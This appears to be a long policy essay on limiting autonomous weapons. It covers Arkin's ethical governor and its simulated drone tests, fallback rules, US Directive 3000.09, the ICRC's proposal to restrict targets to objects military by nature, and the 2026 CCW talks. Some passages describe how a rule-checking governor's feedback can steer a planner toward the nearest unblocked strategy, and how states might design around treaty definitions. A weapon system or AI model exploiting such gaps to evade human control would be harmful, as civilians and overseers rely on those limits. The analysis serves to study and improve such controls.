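This order favors effectiveness over safety. The search stops at the most effective weapon that stays under the ceiling, even if another weapon would do nearly as well with much less harm. At level 5 there is no ceiling, although the law of proportionality has no exemption for important targets. The numbers are hypothetical, but any real version would need someone to rate each target, and a commander eager to attack could rate it higher.

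### Two simulated missions

Arkin and his coauthors describe two tests with a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its controller proposed attacking every enemy it recognized. The targets had an importance rating of only 2.

In the first test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, found that a prohibition applied and blocked the attack.

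In the second, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. An obligation applied to the convoy, and no prohibition applied to the convoy itself, so the governor went on to choose a weapon and a position. It rejected positions where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then found one that spared both and allowed the attack, even though it could kill the people in the taxi.

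Judging by the weapon data, a better option may have existed. The GBU-12 had a 90% chance of success and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had only a 20% chance, but its radius was 20 feet, so the area of danger was 10,000 times smaller. If each shot succeeded independently, four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance, and they would probably have spared the taxi. The published algorithm would not have compared the two options, because the bomb came in under the ceiling first.

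These tests show only that the logic can work when the facts are right. The simulation supplied correctly identified targets, so it didn't test recognition. The controller was also easy to constrain, since it simply proposed attacking whatever it saw. A planner that searches for the best plan would be much harder to contain, especially since the governor reports which rule blocked an attack so that the robot can replan. This feedback can help the robot find an acceptable plan, but it also points the planner toward the nearest unblocked strategy. Arkin and his coauthors expected that a deployed version would constrain the controller too.

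### Wrong facts and vague rules

The governor forbids attacks that aren't listed as permitted, but it still tends to treat an unlisted hospital as if it weren't there. The prohibition on attacks near medical facilities applies only if the governor has generated a statement that the target is near one, which it won't do if no map or sensor reveals the hospital. Designers could reverse this default by writing obligations that apply only when somebody has recently confirmed that no protected place is nearby.

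The governor also assesses the target afresh each time the controller proposes an attack, so after correctly rejecting a civilian truck many times, it could still mistake it for a military one the next time. Requiring several approvals in a row would be safer.

Even with perfect facts, somebody has to turn each law into a condition that software can evaluate, and this can change what the law bans. The text of the cemetery rule bans attacks on cultural property, but its logical form bans attacks on any recognized target *near* a cultural landmark, which is considerably wider. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and how close to one an attack is allowed. The convoy close to the hospital triggered no such ban, because the governor ruled out a release position only if the bomb would damage the hospital. The radius for damage to buildings was 500 feet, a quarter of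 the radius for civilian casualties. People in the hospital could therefore be within the casualty radius without triggering the prohibition, though the governor would count them in its estimate of casualties.

Other rules, such as the ban on attacking soldiers who are surrendering, depend on what people intend. The governor's algorithm changes the status of a target that has surrendered and sends friendly forces a request to take prisoners, but something else has to recognize the surrender first.

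### Criticisms and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, argued that autonomous weapons risked breaking the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from combatants. His *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* appeared in 2010, in the same volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics* as Arkin's case for ethical autonomy. Lucas (2021) cites the two together.

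Arkin and his coauthors had conceded that accurate recognition was a "major assumption" of their work, though they believed it would eventually be possible. Arkin replied more broadly that the standard should be human soldiers, who also make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes out of fear or anger. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence.

Human performance seems the right comparison, but two simulated missions can't show whether a robot would do better or worse than a human. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2009, which helps robots recognize tanks and warships. It helps less with questions an image can't answer, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Better vision also doesn't settle how much civilian harm is excessive. Whoever fills in the governor's table and rates the target makes that judgment.

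The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in 2007, that it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) responded in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* with software that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission. The governor supports this by storing a plain description of each rule and its source, which a person can read before accepting responsibility.

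This ensures that somebody is answerable, which is fair only if that person could have foreseen what the weapon would do. An operator can reasonably answer for a short list of readable rules, but much less easily for the errors of a neural network that determines which objects the rules apply to.

In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin argues that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because the robot may use lethal force only in support of a mission that people have given it. That is true, but it is a weak form of control, because a Harpy drone searching for radars hours after launch is also carrying out a mission that people gave it.

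### What to do instead of firing

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot holds fire, reports the reason and carries on with its mission. If it isn't certain enough about a target, it can also maneuver to get a better look. Holding fire and carrying on is a sensible fallback for a drone hunting convoys, since the risk in waiting is usually just a missed target. Other systems may need to withdraw or ask a human.

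| Fallback | Time it needs | Loss from not firing | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | Small if another chance will come, severe if the target is about to strike | Shelter beside protected places |
| Withdraw | Often minutes, plus room to move | Leaves whatever the system was guarding | Provoke a retreat to open a gap |
| Ask a human | Seconds to minutes, plus a working link | The same as holding fire until an answer comes | Jam the link, or create more doubtful cases than staff can handle |

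Even asking a human, which looks like the safest choice, always requires a second fallback in case nobody answers. If the system then holds fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its radio. If it fires, jamming removes the human check when the system is unsure. For a drone looking for targets, holding fire is clearly better. Predictably holding fire near hospitals gives enemy troops a reason to hide there, but that is a consequence of obeying the law, and human soldiers face it too.

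Missile defense is the hard case, because doing nothing may kill everyone the system is supposed to protect. Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 miles away, approaching at 600 miles per hour. The ship has 90 seconds to shoot it down. If each attempt takes 25 seconds and has an independent 70% chance of success, the ship has time for three attempts, and the missile gets through 2.7% of the time. If the system must first wait 30 seconds for an officer's answer, the ship has time for only two attempts, and the missile gets through 9% of the time. If one officer had to answer for ten missiles in turn, the last answer would come after five minutes.

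The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and firing was the mistake. So a system shouldn't default to firing whenever time is short. It is better to move the human decision earlier. Before an attack, an officer can check that no friendly or civilian aircraft should be coming from a particular direction, then authorize automatic fire against fast, low-flying objects from that direction for the next hour. Someone then watches and can stop the system. For objects that don't fit, the ship can turn, launch decoys or jam the missile's seeker. These measures may not save the ship, but they do little harm if the object turns out to be an airliner.

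### The rule in Directive 3000.09

US policy contains a fallback rule of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will stay within limits on time, area and other conditions that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

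The directive doesn't specify which of the two a weapon should do, or what it should do after breaking off an attack. The rule also doesn't require an allow-list. A commander could set limits so wide that a weapon could attack almost anything without reaching them.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review certain supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or massed attacks, as long as the targets aren't people. A ship's exempt missile defenses still have to end the engagement or request operator input when they can't stay within their limits, so the ship's commander has to set limits wide enough for the attack the commander expects.

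The 2023 version appears to have still been in force in early December 2026, although a revision was overdue. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

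There were no public reports of a new version by early December. One could still exist, but the department would find it hard to keep it from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The memorandum doesn't mention the rule about ending an engagement or asking. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct, so the rule could survive the revision.

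### Changing a list during combat

An allow-list needs updating to stay useful as the enemy adapts, but it offers little protection if anybody can change it. Arkin's governor handles this by keeping the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement in separate databases. Changing the laws of war requires "two-key" permission, while the rules of engagement are easier to change. People can also switch any rule on or off, either to fit the rules to a mission or to override them. The paper doesn't specify whether switching off a law-of-war prohibition needs both keys. Both should be required, because switching off a prohibition removes the same protection as deleting it.

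The approval a change needs should depend more on whether it restricts or expands the system's authority to fire than on which database it is in. A soldier who sees children enter a building should be able to add a prohibition at once, without a second approval. If the soldier is wrong, the usual result is a missed target. Adding a permission or removing a prohibition can cause a wrongful attack, so at least two people should approve it. Missile defense is again an exception, since a mistaken prohibition could leave a ship open to attack. An enemy who broke into the network could also add prohibitions on purpose, so the system has to verify who is making the change.

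Large changes take much longer under Directive 3000.09. If a new version of an approved weapon has targets different enough to fall outside the original approval, it needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. Adding one more model of tank to an anti-tank weapon's targets might not require new reviews, but adding pickup trucks probably would. The armed forces therefore have an incentive to seek a broad initial approval, so that they can make changes later without another senior review.

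A review that takes weeks is too slow when a new type of drone appears. But an allow-list for automatic fire doesn't have to restrict the weapon's operators, who can shoot at the new drones themselves, within the rules of engagement, while others examine the recordings and write an entry. If there are too many drones for the operators to handle, two officers could approve an entry that covers one area and expires after a few hours.

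Manufacturers can often write a new entry fastest because they know the software. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore prepare an update, but would need the government's approval to add a target.

An entry can also become broader without anyone editing it. Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator of a *semi-autonomous* weapon select a specific group of targets, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one. If they do, "that formation" has in effect become "any tank in the area", and no officer has approved the wider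 entry. The safer reading is that the approval lapsed when the formation broke up, and that the drones should hold fire until an operator selects new targets. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drones may have to return without attacking.

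## Treaty proposals: limiting autonomous weapons to certain types of target

Directive 3000.09 governs only the US armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A treaty could set limits for many countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and let the rest attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships. A United Nations expert group included a similar limit in its drafts but later dropped it.

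### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC holds that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they have to make that judgment when they activate it, so the ICRC treats every strike as an attack that begins at activation. It cites as a precedent the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several duties that normally apply to an attack take effect when soldiers lay the mine.

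The user of an autonomous weapon can't know what will trigger it, so they can judge a strike lawful in advance only if whatever triggers the weapon will still be a lawful target at the time. The weapon therefore has to be limited to types of target whose legal status probably won't change before the strike.

An object can qualify as a military objective on four grounds, some much more stable than others.

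| Ground | Example | What could end its status |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, a warship or a military radar | The crew surrender |
| Location | A hill that overlooks the fighting | The front moves on |
| Purpose (intended future use) | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | The enemy take another route |
| Use | A hotel where troops are staying | The troops leave |

A weapon with a target profile for the bridge would have to detect what an enemy commander intends, and one with a profile for the hotel would have to detect who is inside. Target profiles are therefore suited mainly to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An enemy tank is a military objective almost anywhere in a war, and few civilian objects resemble one.

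The chance that a target's legal status changes after a weapon is activated depends on the type of target and how long the weapon is active. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It gives the chance of at least one change, assuming that status changes at random, on average once an hour for a soldier in battle, once every six hours for a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned, and once every 100 days for a warship.

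| Target | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier in battle | 15% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Requisitioned truck | 3% | 15% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Warship | 0.007% | 0.04% | 1% | 26% |

The type of target matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for a day. But circumstances are more likely to change while a mine waits a month for a warship than while a drone searches for trucks for an hour. Limiting the types of target therefore isn't enough by itself, and the ICRC also wants limits on duration, area and the number of strikes.

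The figures also suggest an objection to banning drones from attacking requisitioned trucks. If a drone searches for only ten minutes, a truck is unlikely to change status in that time. The best answer is probably that the drone would still have to tell the requisitioned truck from an identical civilian one next to it, which its sensors mostly can't do.

### Why people are off the list

The ICRC would exclude people as targets. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and the signs of that change are ambiguous. France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as an offer to negotiate. Sensor data may also look much the same whether a soldier is laying down a rifle or about to raise it.

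Whether a person is a lawful target sometimes depends on motive, which no sensor can measure. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy becomes a lawful target while doing so. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that can't recognize surrender or serious wounds might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on fighting without quarter.

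An autonomous weapon limited to targeting objects could still attack people who are trying to surrender, such as a tank crew. The ICRC accepts that some risk remains and argues only that it is lower than for weapons that target people. Its rule would also still allow autonomous weapons to kill people, since most tanks and warships have crews.

### Two bans and a permitted list

The proposal combines two bans with a short allow-list, much as Arkin's governor requires a permission and no prohibitions. One ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain. The ICRC thinks this would probably include some swarms and weapons that keep learning after activation. The other ban would cover weapons that target people.

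All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Users would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and stop it in time, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

The ban on targeting people adds protection even though a list of permitted objects already excludes them. In the wording that the ICRC proposed to the UN group in August 2026, the ban covers developing weapons that target people as well as using them, while the list covers only use. The ban would also still protect people if states rejected the list.

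Article 36's idea of a target profile gives treaty writers something specific to regulate. A rule can state what a profile may represent, whatever the weapon looks like and whether or not it contains AI. The ICRC's wording applies to any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons", which covers both a pressure plate set to a person's weight and a neural network trained on photographs of soldiers.

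### What the UN drafts kept and dropped

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had the task of agreeing on elements of an instrument. The group worked from a "rolling text", which its chair revised between rounds.

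Under the December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", keep autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter" and "restrict their use to military objects". Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning, so software could not add its own entries to a target list.

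These clauses only set out what states "should" do, whereas the text's general bans on unlawful attacks are absolute. They also set no numerical limits, so a state that let a weapon attack 100 types of target across 1,000 square miles for a month could say that it had limited types, area and duration.

The phrase "military objects" is also ambiguous, because the legal term is "military objective". The ICRC reads the phrase as objects that are military by nature. If it means any military objective, it adds nothing to existing law, which already forbids attackers from targeting any other object.

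In February 2025, Article 36 (2025) criticized an earlier version of the December text for lacking a clear requirement that users adequately understand the weapon and its potential effects, and for not giving serious attention to weapons that target people. The December text partly addressed the first criticism with clauses on testing, training and anticipating the weapon's effects. It also called for measures against bias, one of Article 36's concerns, but still did not ban weapons that target people.

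The chair issued another version in June 2026 and a draft final report in July. The July draft no longer contained the limit on military objects, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and it still had no ban on targeting people. It kept the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December text had mentioned by name.

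Between December and July, the drafts became stricter about how well a weapon must work and looser about what it may attack. Under the July version, a state could build a drone to hunt requisitioned trucks if the state was satisfied that it could predict the results. A limit on types of target would have ruled out such a drone without anyone having to assess the state's predictions.

The ICRC asked the group to put the limit back and add the ban on targeting people. It warned that such weapons could also spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. Yet it endorsed the draft as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, presumably because it thought a weak text was better than starting again.

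More than 40 states were also ready to negotiate from the group's text when the March 2026 session began, according to Varella (2026). By August the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The final session was hurried. Documents listed by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, show that the chair was still suggesting changes to the definition of an autonomous weapon on August 31, the first day. A revised draft followed on September 3, and the session ended the next day. The group adopted its final report by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report "heavily watered-down" and compares that weakening with how the two countries weakened later proposals. This account isn't neutral, because it comes from Lex International, which advocates a treaty.

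### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations beforehand, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, Løvold reports.

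Delegates then dropped parts of the plan one by one. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 delegates had removed both phrases, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

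According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the result allows two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. The mandate no longer commits anyone to a list of banned weapons or of permitted targets, though states can still propose either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

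Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done this before with landmines. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most states thought the restrictions on anti-personnel mines were inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty that banned those mines completely. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, even though some military powers have been reluctant to give up their mines. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also go ahead without Russia or the United States, but it wouldn't bind them, and they are among the countries most likely to build such weapons.

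### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Critics say both countries mainly want freedom to develop them. That may be true, but the argument could still be right, and the ICRC's own paper gives it some support. The ICRC writes that existing law already imposes strict constraints, and that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should lead to many of the limits the ICRC recommends. If so, a treaty would partly repeat the law and partly ban attacks that are now lawful, such as a strike on a requisitioned truck in an empty desert.

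The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so an agreed text would make the law clearer. It also argues that bans work best before armies have a weapon, citing the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. The point about clarity seems right. The historical examples are weaker, because armies could give up those weapons without losing much. A drone that can still find its target when the enemy jams its radio is much harder to give up, and some autonomous weapons are already in use.

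Another objection is that the ICRC asks for too much certainty. It wants users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, but the duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible. Suppose a weapon makes 20 strikes, each with an independent 1% chance of mistakenly hitting a civilian object. The chance of at least one such mistake is 18%, so on a literal reading of the ICRC's requirement, nobody could activate the weapon. A commander who ordered the same 20 strikes one at a time, with the same error rate, might well obey the law every time.

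The ICRC softens its standard elsewhere, where it requires users to consider "reasonably foreseeable" changes and predict effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. The objection to this version is much weaker. But a state that wanted to attack trucks could then argue that its predictions were reasonable, which is a good reason to have a fixed list of target types as well.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari challenges the ICRC on timing. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon is about to strike, so nobody can complete it at activation, when that object is still unknown. Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and picking out the individual target. Proportionality also has to wait, because the question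 arises only once the target is known to be a military objective.

If Sari is right, someone who thinks that machines must never make legal assessments could conclude that no autonomous weapon can fully comply, which is a stricter position than the ICRC's. Someone who would let a machine do part of the assessment could instead conclude that the list of permitted targets should grow as sensors improve.

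Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature makes sense on either view, at least for now. A person can settle most of the legal question about a tank in advance, so that the weapon mainly has to recognize the tank, whereas the weapon would have to determine what a requisitioned truck was being used for.

### Three hard cases

A list of permitted targets does not protect an enemy warship that surrenders while an autonomous weapon is searching for it. The ship is still military by nature and still matches the weapon's target profile. But its crew are now protected, and sinking it probably offers no definite military advantage, because the attacker can capture it. A supervisor could prevent the strike if the weapon can still receive an order to stop, and a surrender is less likely to happen during a short search. Sea mines often have neither safeguard. States recognized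 part of this problem in 1907, when they agreed that some contact mines must become harmless if the user loses control of them.

An attack on a military radar beside a hospital might kill patients, even if the radar is correctly listed and remains a military target. The ICRC's condition that no civilians or civilian objects be present would rule out the strike. The December 2025 text required only a defined perimeter, which could include the hospital.

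Many radars can move, so the user also has to consider where one might be later. A radar on a truck that travels at 30 miles per hour could reach any hospital within 60 miles during a two-hour search. The user can draw a search area that contains no hospitals, but the enemy can then protect radars from autonomous weapons by parking them in towns. Existing law would still let a pilot attack such a radar if the expected civilian harm wasn't excessive. The ICRC's rule therefore protects civilians, but the attacker's pilots may have to fly closer to air defenses.

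The value of hitting a radar can also change during the search, and a drone that recognizes only radar signals won't detect the change. The ICRC accepts that commanders may weigh each strike as part of a wider attack on an air-defense system. But if the first few strikes open a safe route for aircraft, destroying one more radar may achieve very little, and civilian harm that was acceptable an hour earlier may have become excessive.

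The drawback of the permitted list is clearest when the enemy mounts rocket launchers on civilian trucks. As a weapon, the launcher is military by nature, while the truck is a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it. The list could arguably include a profile for raised launch tubes. But once the crew lower the tubes and cover them with a tarpaulin, an autonomous weapon's sensors may detect only a truck, and the weapon would have to let it pass even if the launcher had fired on a city ten minutes earlier.

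Under the treaty, a person who watched the launch could still follow the truck and lawfully attack it with another weapon. But following every such truck would take many people and drones. The rule might also encourage armies to put more launchers on civilian trucks, which would make ordinary drivers less safe.

### Designing around a category

A treaty wouldn't change countries' military objectives, so some would look for ways around its restrictions. The simplest would be to claim that a weapon isn't autonomous. The December and June drafts both defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operator. A state could argue that its operators take part in the selection when they load the target profiles. Sari points out that if selection includes this human choice of category, it is never fully automatic. The December text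 closed this loophole by stating that a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human sets the parameters of its targets.

Token human intervention is harder to exclude. An operator who approves 50 targets with one tap has intervened but has probably not examined any of them. To prevent this, a treaty would have to specify what the operator must see and how much time they must have.

A manufacturer could also choose as a target an object that people carry. Rifles and machine guns are enemy weapons, which the ICRC counts as military by nature. A drone with a target profile for rifles would nominally attack only objects, but it would also attack whoever was holding a rifle, including a soldier about to surrender. The ICRC's proposed ban would probably cover such a drone, since a rifle profile in effect represents a person, but a manufacturer could dispute that. A treaty could remove the doubt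 by excluding anything that a person can carry or wear from the permitted targets.

A profile that its manufacturer calls "armored vehicle" might also accept tractors. Testers would have to check what it accepts, including by testing it on civilian objects from the places where the weapon might operate.

Inspections would be less useful for autonomous weapons than for mines, whose triggers are physical parts. An inspector might confirm that a drone's target library contains only tanks, but its owner could add trucks the next day. Investigators might learn about the change only after an attack, and only if they could recover the software and show that the drone had chosen the target itself.

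Designing a weapon to fit a treaty's definition can serve the treaty's purpose rather than evade it. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions doesn't ban weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to engage a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. A manufacturer that meets the conditions has built the less indiscriminate weapon that the negotiating states were prepared to accept. A permitted list for autonomous weapons could have a similar effect if its conditions covered how the weapon performs, including how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank.
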